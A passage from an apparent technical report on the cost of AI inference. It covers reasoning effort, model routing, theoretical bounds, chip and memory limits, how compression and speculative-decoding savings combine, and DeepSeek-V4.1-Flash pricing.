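| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| MathArena Apex (very hard competition problems) | 25.3% | 65.6% |

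The extra tokens more than double the score on MathArena Apex but barely raise it on GPQA Diamond. Settings between 60 and 80 achieve most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half the tokens. A user who can accept slightly lower accuracy can therefore halve the cost of output without a new model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recipe, with an effort setting and a penalty proportional to length. After RL, the model matched its earlier DeepSWE performance with fewer tokens and made better use of large budgets.

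Length penalties can backfire when they reward brevity for its own sake. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates search queries, points out that a short answer may be efficient or may just be a popular guess that ignores the input. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model eventually stopped reasoning and its queries no longer reflected the input. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that rewarding short answers shortened a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning at first, without making it less accurate. Later in training, the reasoning grew longer again, mainly in wrong answers.

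### Matching effort and model to the task

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured how much a poor choice of effort costs by running eight models at several effort levels on two sets of exam-style questions and two agent benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from input tokens, because the agent made 28 calls to the model instead of 15 and reread its history each time.

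Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. For an agent, the cheapest setting is the one that minimises tokens over the whole task, and some reasoning before each step can lower that total.

Models were poor at choosing their own effort from the task description. It worked better to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest if the answer failed a check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this rule cut the median cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on SWE-Bench Pro, while solving at least as many tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it raised success for all eight models but raised the cost for four of them. Sun and colleagues used the benchmarks' own checks, which many real tasks lack. The rule also has an advantage over a single run because it allows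 a second attempt.

Routing applies the same idea to the choice of model, sending easy queries to a small model and hard ones to a large model. This lowers the average price per token rather than the number of tokens. As with agents that hand routine calls to small models, the queries that still need the large model limit the saving.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router, one that always picked the best model for each query, could match the quality of the best single model at 85% lower cost. Real routers have to predict which model to use, and their results are mixed. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews an early router that cut costs 3.7-fold on chat questions but only about 1.5-fold on school mathematics, where it also reached only 87% of GPT-4's score. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a large comparison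 in which several sophisticated routers didn't consistently beat simple baselines. The 85% estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit for a given set of models than to a forecast.

### How much models differ at equal accuracy

Comparing models gives some idea of how many tokens are unnecessary. On AIME problems that five models all solved, the trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. On the everyday tests in *GardenBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 had similar accuracy, but Claude Fable 5 used under 1,000 output tokens and Kimi K2 used over 3,000.

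*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports a 20-fold range in output tokens per solved problem, from 0.32 million for GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.7 million for Kimi K2.6. Most of that range comes from differences in how many problems the models solved. The figures imply that four of the models solved three problems each, and these four models averaged from 22,000 tokens per attempt (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 80,000 (Claude Opus 4.6), a 3.6-fold difference.

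Verbosity seems to be largely a habit that models learn in training. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks and found that their relative token use was the same on tasks they all solved as on tasks they all failed. The models that used fewer tokens viewed and edited fewer files and repeated themselves less. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 3.3-fold difference in token use between 7-billion-parameter models of similar accuracy. It also cites a study of 25 models in which the number of tokens spent beyond what the answer needed varied about ninefold and had little to do with model size.

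Known methods could therefore probably cut a verbose model's output two- to fourfold. These comparisons are rough because models divide text into tokens differently. They also don't show how much shorter the most concise models' output could get.

### Proved lower bounds on reasoning

Some problems need reasoning that grows with the size of the input. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, proved this for a simplified model of a transformer called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Divide the text at any point into an earlier and a later part. To produce the next token, a BAPO can use everything in the later part, but only two things from the earlier part:

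- a summary of *a* bits, which it has to prepare without seeing the later part
- up to *b* individual tokens, which it can choose after seeing the later part

Neither *a* nor *b* can grow with the input. The BAPO can do unlimited computation on this information, so the bounds hold whatever each step computes.

One of the problems, majority, is to decide whether a string of *n* zeros and ones has more ones than zeros. A BAPO needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to *n*. To prove this, Tomlinson and colleagues suppose that it uses far fewer. They construct more than 2^a different beginnings for the string, arranged so that the BAPO looks up the same tokens in all of them. Since there are only 2^a possible summaries, two of the beginnings must share one. The construction ensures that these two remain indistinguishable to the BAPO at every later step, so it writes the same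 reasoning and gives the same answer for both. But some ending makes ones the majority after one beginning and not after the other, so one of the answers is wrong.

The same kind of bound holds for finding a path through a network and for finding three numbers with a certain sum. It doesn't hold for every problem that needs reasoning. If each entry in a list gives the position of another, following *k* of these links takes only about *k* tokens, however long the list is.

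GPT-5.2 behaved much as the theory predicts on inputs of up to 101 items. Its accuracy on majority and the other two problems fell to the level of guessing without reasoning but was nearly perfect with it, and its token use when reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input. But it used more tokens than it needed. With its hidden reasoning turned off, a 200-word written explanation was enough for near-perfect accuracy on two of the three problems at the largest size, while 50 or 100 words were too few.

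These theorems hold for BAPOs, but they limit the cost of real tasks only loosely. They show how the number of reasoning tokens grows with the input, but not how many a given input needs, and a real model with more capacity per pass could need far fewer. They also don't account for tools. An agent can count the ones in a string of any length by writing a single line of code, and running it costs almost nothing by comparison. For many tasks, the length of the answer is a more practical minimum, since a model needs at least 5,000 tokens to write a 5,000-token report.

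### Thinking longer or using a bigger model

Apart from attention, the arithmetic for a task is proportional to active parameters times tokens. A model with three times the active parameters is therefore cheaper only if it needs less than a third of the tokens. In Denain's FrontierMath example, the model with the more expensive tokens cost much less overall. Conversely, DeepSeek-V4-Flash can make up for its smaller size by writing more tokens.

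Ord cites estimates that using 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as using 100 times as much training compute. By the usual rule for dividing a training budget, the model trained with more compute would have about ten times as many parameters, so each token would cost about ten times as much. That is still far cheaper than having the smaller model reason for 1,000 times as long. One of the estimates dates from 2021, before reasoning models existed, so the ratio may be quite different now. The estimates suggest that long reasoning is a poor substitute for a much better model, although it can be a cheap way to make up a small difference in capability.

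The trade also depends on how much a model can work out in a single pass, without intermediate reasoning tokens. Denain notes that this ability seems to be growing exponentially, so problems that once took a long chain of reasoning may eventually need only a few tokens. The growth doesn't seem to come from RL, and it may depend on larger models. If a model needs a tenth of the tokens but each one costs five times as much, the cost of the task falls only by half.

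## How far are chips and data centres from their limits?

The last factor in the cost identity is the price of computing, for example the cost of a chip-second. Better hardware lowers the cost per token only as a provider buys new chips, whereas better software lowers it on chips the provider already owns.

### Waste that software can remove

Chips rarely run near their rated arithmetic speed when they serve language models. Erdil estimated that they reach about 17% of it during decode and at least 50% during prefill. Much of the shortfall in decode comes from waiting for memory, which larger batches reduce, but some of it is waste.

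*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured some of this waste by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents on NVIDIA and AMD chips. In its runs of DeepSeek's V4 models, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier steps and can be read from the KV cache. In one set-up of the model MiniMax M3 on four chips, only 28.8% of the input was read from the cache, when the theoretical maximum was 96.0%. The software therefore processed about 18 times as much input as necessary. This happened because each chip kept a private part of the cache, so a session sent to the wrong chip had to start again. At a slightly higher load, this set-up produced only 60% as much as one in which all four chips worked on every session.

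Many providers run prefill and decode on separate machines so that a long prompt doesn't delay other users' next tokens and each group of machines can use the batch size that suits it. The best NVIDIA results for V4-Pro relied on this separation. On AMD's MI355X, it brought only slight gains at high throughput and slowed responses at low loads, which Quilici and colleagues attribute to immature software.

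Software can matter more than the choice of chip. With the same program serving Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user, NVIDIA's chips performed over 20 times as well as AMD's. But on two other models, AMD's chips running AMD's own serving program beat NVIDIA's GB300 on performance per dollar at some speeds.

doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) gives a direct measure of what better software can do for installed chips. The company used its optimisation system, Maxwell, to rewrite the software that serves DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. Peak throughput rose to three times that of vLLM. doubleAI sells this kind of work and reports one model, and large providers have tuned their own software, so they probably have less to gain. But if the figure is right, vLLM was using at most a third of what the chips could deliver.

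Chips also stand idle when requests are few or arrive unevenly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of inference, treats output as

**tokens per second = U × the smaller of (arithmetic speed ÷ arithmetic per token) and (power ÷ energy per token)**

where *U* is the share of physically possible output that a service achieves. The paper puts *U* at 0.3 to 0.7, based on other studies. Full use would therefore raise output 1.4- to 3.3-fold, though providers need some spare capacity for busy hours. Idle time may already be shrinking, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

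### What limits decode on different kinds of chip

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled how fast decode could be on current and future hardware with perfect software. Their model, LIMINAL, like Erdil's, calculates the time for a pass as the longer of its arithmetic time and its memory time, plus a communication delay. The delay comes from three exchanges between chips in every layer, which take 1.5 microseconds each when the AI model runs on more than 16 chips.

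One example is Llama 3 70B running at 8 bits on 128 chips, each with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Reading the weights takes 0.14 milliseconds per token and the 240 exchanges take 0.36, so one user gets about 2,000 tokens per second. Infinitely fast memory would raise that only to about 2,800, because the exchanges would take just as long.

Davies and colleagues compared five kinds of memory. HBM3e and HBM4 are generations of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, while 3D-stacked memory sits on top of the processor. SRAM is memory on the processor itself. The fifth kind is also SRAM, but on a wafer-scale chip, which is a single chip made from a whole disc of silicon. The table also shows how long each chip would take to read its entire memory.

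| Memory | Bandwidth per chip, TB/s | Capacity per chip | Time to read all of it | Chips needed to hold Llama 3 70B | Main limit for a fast service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 4 | 96 GB | 24 ms | 1 | Bandwidth, for large models |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB | 11 ms | 1 | Communication delay |
| 3D-stacked | 30 | 36 GB | 1.2 ms | 2 | Communication delay |
| SRAM | 117 | 0.5 GB | 0.004 ms | about 140 | Capacity |
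| Wafer-scale SRAM | 2,250 | 11 GB | 0.005 ms | 7 | Capacity |

Arithmetic capacity is rarely the limit. With few users, the matrix units run at no more than 1% of their capacity. The exception is DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short contexts, which uses all the arithmetic capacity of the first three designs.

Chips built for speed cost more per token because each has little memory. A provider has to buy many of them just to store the weights, and has little room for many users' caches at once, so the hardware cost is spread over few tokens. For Llama 3 70B with short contexts, the wafer-scale design reached 1.6 times the top speed of HBM3e, and at that speed it produced at least ten times as many tokens per watt. At ordinary speeds, both SRAM designs were nearly ten times less cost-effective than the others.

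Serving each user at extreme speed greatly reduces any chip's output per watt. With HBM3e, cutting each user's speed by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, raised total output per watt nearly 30-fold.

These are calculations, not measurements, and Davies and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which sells the kind of chip that performs best in them. They use output per watt as a stand-in for cost. The delays they assume are also optimistic. Erdil assumed over 10 microseconds per exchange between H100s, including the time to launch the computation. But the conclusion about capacity doesn't depend on these details, and it fits Groq's chips, which are fast, though a large model needs hundreds of them.

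### What newer chips have achieved

Quilici and colleagues found that NVIDIA's B300, using 4-bit numbers, gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 on Qwen3.5. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark as independent and vendor-neutral, although engineers from NVIDIA and AMD contribute to the software it tests.

Cheaper arithmetic explains only part of the factor of 12. Epoch AI puts the closely related GB300 at 2.3 times the H100's peak performance per dollar, counting a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones doubles this to about 4.7. The remaining factor of roughly 2.6 probably reflects memory, faster links and better-tuned software, though the two sources also measure cost differently.

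NVIDIA reports much larger gains for Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives the company's own measurements, which show up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on agent tasks and a 35-fold lower cost per token. Raw chip speed can't account for a 30-fold gain over the GB300, because Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is only about 9 times as fast as that of the much older H100, and its bandwidth is less than 6 times as high. An "up to" figure can come from comparing the chips at a serving speed that the GB300 barely reaches, where its cost per token is extremely high. A provider that serves at ordinary speeds should expect a much smaller gain.

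There is less independent evidence about chips designed only for inference. In August 2026, AgentX covered only NVIDIA and AMD products, with Google's TPUs due later in the year, and Epoch AI's price data leave out Groq and Cerebras. Epoch AI does include Google's TPU v6e and puts its peak performance per dollar at 5.9 times the H100's. But it prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while its prices for NVIDIA's chips include NVIDIA's profit. Some of the possible saving on hardware is therefore profit margin, which competition could remove without technical progress.

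### Trends in price, energy and bandwidth

Epoch AI found that peak performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36 to 66%). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation.

Energy efficiency has improved almost as fast, by 40% a year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). The speed of 16-bit arithmetic per chip has risen 36% a year (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*), while memory bandwidth has grown 28% a year, according to a Stanford course page based on Epoch AI estimates.

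The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth matters because decode depends mainly on bandwidth. If both trends continue, a chip's arithmetic speed grows 6% a year relative to its bandwidth, and the critical batch doubles in about 11 years. A provider that can't fill the larger batches pays for arithmetic it can't use. At long contexts, where reading the KV cache takes up most of the decode time, the cost per token falls only as fast as the cost of bandwidth.

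The gap hasn't widened steadily. From the H100 to Rubin, the critical batch rose from about 295 to 456 at 8 bits but fell to 208 at 16 bits. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also from Epoch AI, finds that the world's capacity for agent tasks grew nearly twice as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Newer chips have evidently improved at inference by more than their arithmetic suggests.

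Memory capacity is a more immediate problem. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200. Because the weights take up the same amount of memory on both, this roughly doubled the space for caches in Quilici and colleagues' tests, from 22 to 43 million tokens. But capacity per chip rose only about 3% from Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation, to Rubin (Elmeleegy, 2026, *More Performance From Every Byte*).

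High-bandwidth memory has also become scarce. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used over 90% of the world's production in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. Cheaper arithmetic can do little to reduce the cost of this memory, which Somala says now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

### How far physics allows

Erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit:

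**minimum energy = kT ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It is firm, but it applies only to operations that erase information.

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, compare this limit with the energy that current models use. They assume a token contains 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. Producing a token takes about 1.8 joules in practice, or 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

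That gap greatly overstates the usable room for improvement, because it counts only the bits in the finished token. Litowitz and colleagues themselves put the computation needed to produce the token at around 10¹² FLOP, and ordinary chips erase many bits in each operation. Reversible circuits could in principle compute without erasing bits, but nobody has built a practical AI chip that way.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for conventional chips, which use a technology called CMOS. They add up the two main uses of energy:

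**energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²**

A 4-bit operation needs at least about 30 transistor switches and perhaps as many as 3,000. Each switch uses roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because heat would flip bits at random if the energy barrier were smaller. Ho and colleagues drew random values from plausible ranges for each quantity. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times that of the H100 at equal precision.

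Applying these figures to a token of 10¹² FLOP shows where the enormous gap goes:

| Basis for the minimum | Energy per token, joules | Gap from 1.8 joules |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 12 bits per token | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Landauer limit, 30 bits per FLOP | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 million |
| CMOS estimate, 4-bit arithmetic | 0.0002 | 8,500 |
| CMOS estimate, 16-bit arithmetic | 0.003 | 520 |
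| H100 at full 16-bit speed | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The CMOS figure is much less certain than the Landauer limit. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate assumes digital chips with separate memory and electrical wiring, so analog, optical or in-memory computing could exceed it. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100's release in 2022.

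Making arithmetic 207 times as efficient would cut total energy use by a much smaller factor, because reading memory also takes energy and Ho and colleagues mainly consider wires inside the arithmetic units. They put the energy of reading one bit from memory at about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of a 16-bit operation at 0.15. Reading a 4-bit weight then takes 20 picojoules, and using it for 300 tokens, at two operations per token, takes 90. If only the arithmetic improved, the total would fall from 110 picojoules to just over 20, or about fivefold.

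Energy is also a small part of the cost for now. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Cooling and other overheads add 56% to electricity use in an average data centre but only 8 to 9% in the best, according to *Position*. Closing that gap would cut the combined cost of chip and electricity by only about 4%. But where the power supply limits how many chips a site can run, it would allow the site to run about 40% more.

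## Do the separate savings multiply?

The savings from different methods multiply when the methods shrink different terms of a single product, such as the number of parameters and the bits in each one. But the cost of running a model is also a sum of separate expenses, and a method that shrinks one expense leaves the others unchanged. The headline figures of fourfold from 4-bit weights, twofold from pruning, threefold from speculative decoding and tenfold from a smaller cache therefore cannot simply be multiplied to give a 240-fold saving.

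### Shares of the cost

Suppose each expense *i* makes up a share *f* of the cost, and some method divides that expense by *s*. Then

**overall saving = 1 ÷ Σ (fᵢ ÷ sᵢ)**

Computer engineers call the version with one improved part Amdahl's law. If the context cache accounts for 40% of the cost, abolishing it leaves 60%, which is a saving of 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67-fold. If the weights account for the other 60%, the formula gives:

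| Change | Cost that remains | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cache 10 times cheaper | 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 | 1.6-fold |
| Weights 4 times cheaper | 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 | 1.8-fold |
| Both | 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19 | 5.3-fold |

Multiplying the headline factors would give 40. Multiplying the two overall savings gives only 2.8, which is too low. Once the weights cost less, the cache makes up 73% of the remaining cost, so shrinking it saves a larger share than before.

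In the pruning test by Lee and colleagues, making the expert multiplications 1.65 times as fast raised the whole system's output only 1.18-fold. By the formula, those multiplications took up about 39% of the running time.

The formula also assumes that expenses add up. But memory reads and arithmetic overlap, so shortening the quicker of the two saves nothing.

### A common law for compressed weights

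Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, looked for one formula that covers both quantization and sparsity (setting some weights to zero). They trained models in many compressed formats and fitted the loss as

**L = A ÷ (N × ρ)^α + B ÷ D^β + E**

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and ρ the capacity of the format, between 0 and 1. A model with 100 million parameters in a format with a capacity of 0.7 does as well as an uncompressed model with 70 million.

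The effective-parameter formulas described earlier have the same form, but here a simple test that needs no language model predicts the capacity. The test stores random numbers from a bell curve in the format and measures the mean squared error. Then

**ρ = L₀ × tanh(F × log₁⸝₄(error))^C**

The base-¼ logarithm roughly gives the number of useful bits, because each extra bit divides the error by about four. The tanh function levels off, so extra bits eventually stop helping. *L₀*, *F* and *C* are constants fitted once for each type of compression. By this test, 4-bit integers and 4-bit floating-point numbers are both close to the theoretical optimum, so a better 4-bit format can't add much.

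Panferov and colleagues also found that the capacity of a format that is both sparse and quantized is the capacity of the sparse format times that of the quantized one. The same held when they compressed activations as well as weights. The predictions were off by about 0.01, except at 2 bits.

Suppose 4-bit storage keeps 80% of a model's capacity and removing half the weights keeps 70%. Doing both keeps 56%, so the model needs 1.8 times as many parameters to match the original. Each parameter takes an eighth of the memory, so memory use at fixed capability falls by a factor of 8 × 0.56, or about 4.5. Quantization alone reduces it by a factor of 3.2 and sparsity alone by 1.4. The product of these is also about 4.5, so the savings multiply once each is adjusted for lost capacity.

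In practice, sparsity saves less than this because the chip also has to store the positions of the remaining weights. NVIDIA's 2:4 format uses 2 bits for each position, so four 4-bit weights shrink from 16 bits to 12 instead of 8. With the same made-up capacities, the combined saving in memory is 3.0-fold, slightly less than with quantization alone. Sparsity would then be worth adding only if it made the arithmetic fast enough to compensate.

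These models had only 30 to 200 million parameters and were trained in compressed formats from the start. Most tests on larger models used compression after training, and their results are less clear-cut.

### Compressing a finished model twice

Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, combined quantization, pruning and a short round of retraining on four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. All 16 versions that they quantized to 4 bits and then pruned stopped producing sensible text. When they pruned before quantizing, the models still worked, with an average perplexity of about 21.

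Nema and colleagues suggest that 4-bit weights contain too little information to survive pruning. But the order of steps that worked should leave a model with equally few bits and as many zeros, so the procedure is a more likely cause than a lack of information. The 8-bit models also did oddly better than the 16-bit ones when half of their weights were pruned, with perplexities of 22 to 31 compared with 56 to 1,108. Rounding can't restore what pruning removes, so the software may have pruned the two formats differently. The study shows that combining the methods carelessly can ruin a model, but it doesn't establish how far they can be combined.

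Retraining can repair much of the damage. Pruning half of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights raised its perplexity from 12 to 921. Training a small set of added weights for about two minutes brought it down to 24.

Pruning does less harm than usual to ternary models, but it also saves less memory. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) reports that the 2:4 pattern degraded a 16-bit model by 18.8% and a ternary one by 5.7%. One likely reason is that ternary models already contain many zeros. In most of the ternary models examined in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026), 30 to 52% of the weights were zero. Four ternary weights need at least log₂ 24, or 4.6, bits in the 2:4 pattern, compared with 6.3 without it, so removing half of the weights reduces memory by at most 1.4-fold.

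### Two uses for the same idle time

Quantization and speculative decoding both reduce the time that chips spend reading weights, so combining them gives less than the product of their separate speedups. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, using the EAGLE-2 drafter on Llama 3 models. Quantization hardly changed the number of accepted tokens, but it made checking a draft slower relative to an ordinary pass of the main model. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, checking 60 drafted tokens took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass with 16-bit weights and 1.8 times as long with 4-bit weights. The earlier speedup formula assumes that checking a draft takes the same time as an ordinary pass.

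The critical batch explains most of the difference. With 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 can process about 150 tokens in the time it takes to read a dense model's 16-bit weights. Reading 4-bit weights takes a quarter as long, which leaves time for only about 38 tokens. Checking 60 tokens then takes longer than reading the weights, so the extra checking adds time. Drafting also takes up a larger share of the total time, because only the main model has become faster.

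On a consumer chip, the RTX 3090, adding EAGLE-2 to a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters gave no further speedup. Smaller drafts helped the 4-bit models. Zhang and colleagues also put a small model between the drafter and the main model to filter the drafts. This made a 4-bit Llama 3 70B run 2.78 times as fast, which was 1.31 times EAGLE-2's speed. Software can also cause conflicts. In *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), one set-up became slower with speculation because its software for quantized models checked small batches one token at a time.

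The savings from larger batches and speculation overlap in the same way. In the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, going from 1,000 to 3,000 simultaneous conversations cut the cost per token by a factor of 3, and speculation at 1,000 conversations cut it by a factor of 3.4. Doing both still cuts it by only 3.4, rather than the factor of 10 they would give if the savings multiplied. If memory limits the batch, a smaller cache has the same effect as more users. Cheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek's scheduler checked four to six tokens per request when V4-Flash was handling fewer than 200 requests at once, and fewer tokens as the load rose.

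A compressed cache can also help speculation. *QuantSpec* (2025) drafts with a 4-bit copy of the model's own weights and cache. It made generation 1.6 times as fast with 8,000 tokens of context and up to 2.5 times as fast with 128,000, where the cache makes up more of the data read. But some compact caches are harder to combine with drafting. DeepSeek-V4 merges neighbouring tokens into one entry, so an entry is valid only for the exact text that produced it. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) describes how this complicates drafts that branch into several alternatives.

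### Cheaper tokens, but more of them

The number of tokens per task multiplies the cost of each token, so a method that makes tokens cheaper saves less if the model then writes more of them. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured this for models rounded after training:

| Model and precision | Extra reasoning tokens, calibrated or optimised methods | Extra reasoning tokens, simple rounding |
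|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 5 to 12% | 43% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit | 4 to 14% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | 25 to 292% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B, 3-bit | 19 to 60% | not tested |

The extra text was often repetition, such as rechecking the same step. On one set of reasoning tasks, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the original took 285, even though models with 4-bit weights typically generate 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second. Longer answers also occupy cache memory for longer. When Lian and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of Qwen3-30B by 10%, it served 15% fewer requests per second.

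These figures may be somewhat high. Lian and colleagues always picked the most likely next token, which makes reasoning models more prone to repeating themselves. They also used at most 100 questions per benchmark. Training with the rounding in place reduces the problem. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 68% accuracy with 9,500 reasoning tokens. The best version rounded after training averaged 65% with 12,000 tokens, and the original model averaged 73% with 8,500.

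Quantizing a model's memory of its context can have the same effect. *STEPQuant* (2026) found that a Kimi model whose fixed-size attention state was uniformly rounded to 4 bits wrote 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the maximum allowed, and solved almost none of the problems. Rounding the state more selectively kept both output length and accuracy close to normal.

Smaller models lose part of their saving because they fail more often. In the 50-step order task described earlier, the figures imply that the 1.7-billion-parameter model used about 12 times less energy per attempt than the 27-billion-parameter model, but only 4.6 times less per success. The per-success figure assumes that recognising a failure takes no energy.

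### What the compression methods share

Quantization, pruning and distillation all work because a model's weights take up more memory than its abilities require. For stored facts, the counting bound limits the combined saving from all three. A model with 2 bits of facts in each 16-bit parameter can shrink at most eightfold without losing any. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiments, 4-bit training had already used up most of the available saving. Pruning, distillation and still lower precision can together shrink the model by at most the remaining factor of 3.2. Distillation can go further only by dropping facts, which is fine if nobody needs them but changes the model's capability.

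No such count exists for reasoning, but one finding suggests that the same redundancy matters there too. Models trained on more data lose more performance when a developer rounds their weights.

Compression methods can share a limit without each one making the next more harmful. In Panferov's experiments, sparsity reduced the capacity of quantized and unquantized models by the same proportion. *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) describes pruning as almost harmless at first, then steadily worse, and finally ruinous, whereas the damage from quantization grows predictably with model size and data. Light pruning may therefore still do little harm to a quantized model, even though large savings from both methods can't keep multiplying.

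Cache compression exploits redundancy in the context, and better scheduling reduces the time chips sit idle. Neither uses up the redundancy in the weights, so a provider can combine both with a smaller model. How much each lowers the total cost still depends on the share of the cost it affects.

### The savings in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already combines most of these methods. TechNode (2026) reported its off-peak launch prices as RMB 0.02 per million cached input tokens, RMB 1 per million other input tokens and RMB 4 per million output tokens. Prices double at peak hours.

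Take the earlier example of an agent that works for 100 steps, and suppose each step adds 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. At off-peak prices, the run costs:

| Item | Tokens | Charge, RMB | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the history | 9.9 million | 0.20 | 36% |
| New input | 150,000 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Output | 50,000 | 0.20 | 36% |
| Total | | 0.55 (about 8 US cents) | |

DeepSeek (2026) notes that charges for cached input often account for much of the cost of running agents. In this example, cached input cost four times as much as output at Kimi K3's prices, but about the same as output at DeepSeek's. Even if DeepSeek stopped charging for cached input, the bill would fall only 1.6-fold.

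Several savings multiplied to shrink the cache 437-fold since DeepSeek's first model, but tasks didn't become 437 times cheaper because the cache is only one expense. Arithmetic is another. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter, so eliminating that increase would reduce arithmetic at most 1.25-fold.

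The table shows which savings DeepSeek's price already reflects and which might remain. The factors in the last column apply to different parts of the cost, so you can't simply multiply them.

| Part of the cost | Already in the price | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 16 of 552 billion for output, 8 billion for input | 1.6 to 1.9-fold less arithmetic from sparser experts, by a fitted trend, with more memory |
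| Bits per weight | Experts at about 4 bits | About 1.5-fold less memory, by a fitted trend, with more arithmetic |
| Precision of arithmetic | 8-bit activations | Up to 2-fold faster arithmetic with 4-bit activations on new chips |
| Context cache | 890 bytes per token | Perhaps 5-fold smaller, with a modest effect on the bill |
| Tokens per pass | DSpark drafting | Little when batches are large |
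| Training of the model | Distillation from over 40 teachers | A smaller successor of equal ability, by an unknown factor |
| Tokens per task | Nothing, because users pay per token | About 2-fold less output at a lower effort setting, with slightly lower accuracy |
| Time of use | Half price outside peak hours | Nothing further for users who already run at those hours |

Some of the remaining savings work against each other, because going below 4 bits requires more arithmetic and using sparser experts requires more memory. Four-bit activations help only when arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, which happens only with large batches.

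The savings from lower effort and off-peak use multiply, because lower effort reduces the number of tokens and off-peak use halves the price of every token. Moving from the "max" setting to "high" (effort 75 on DeepSeek's scale of 1 to 100) should roughly halve the output. In the example, that would make the run 1.3 times cheaper, including the saving from the agent rereading a shorter history. Running it off-peak as well would make it 2.6 times cheaper in total.

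## How many automated researchers would cheaper inference allow?

If AI models can do AI research, the number of copies a developer can put to work at once is

**copies = usable compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per second per copy)**

where usable compute is the arithmetic speed the chips reach in practice.

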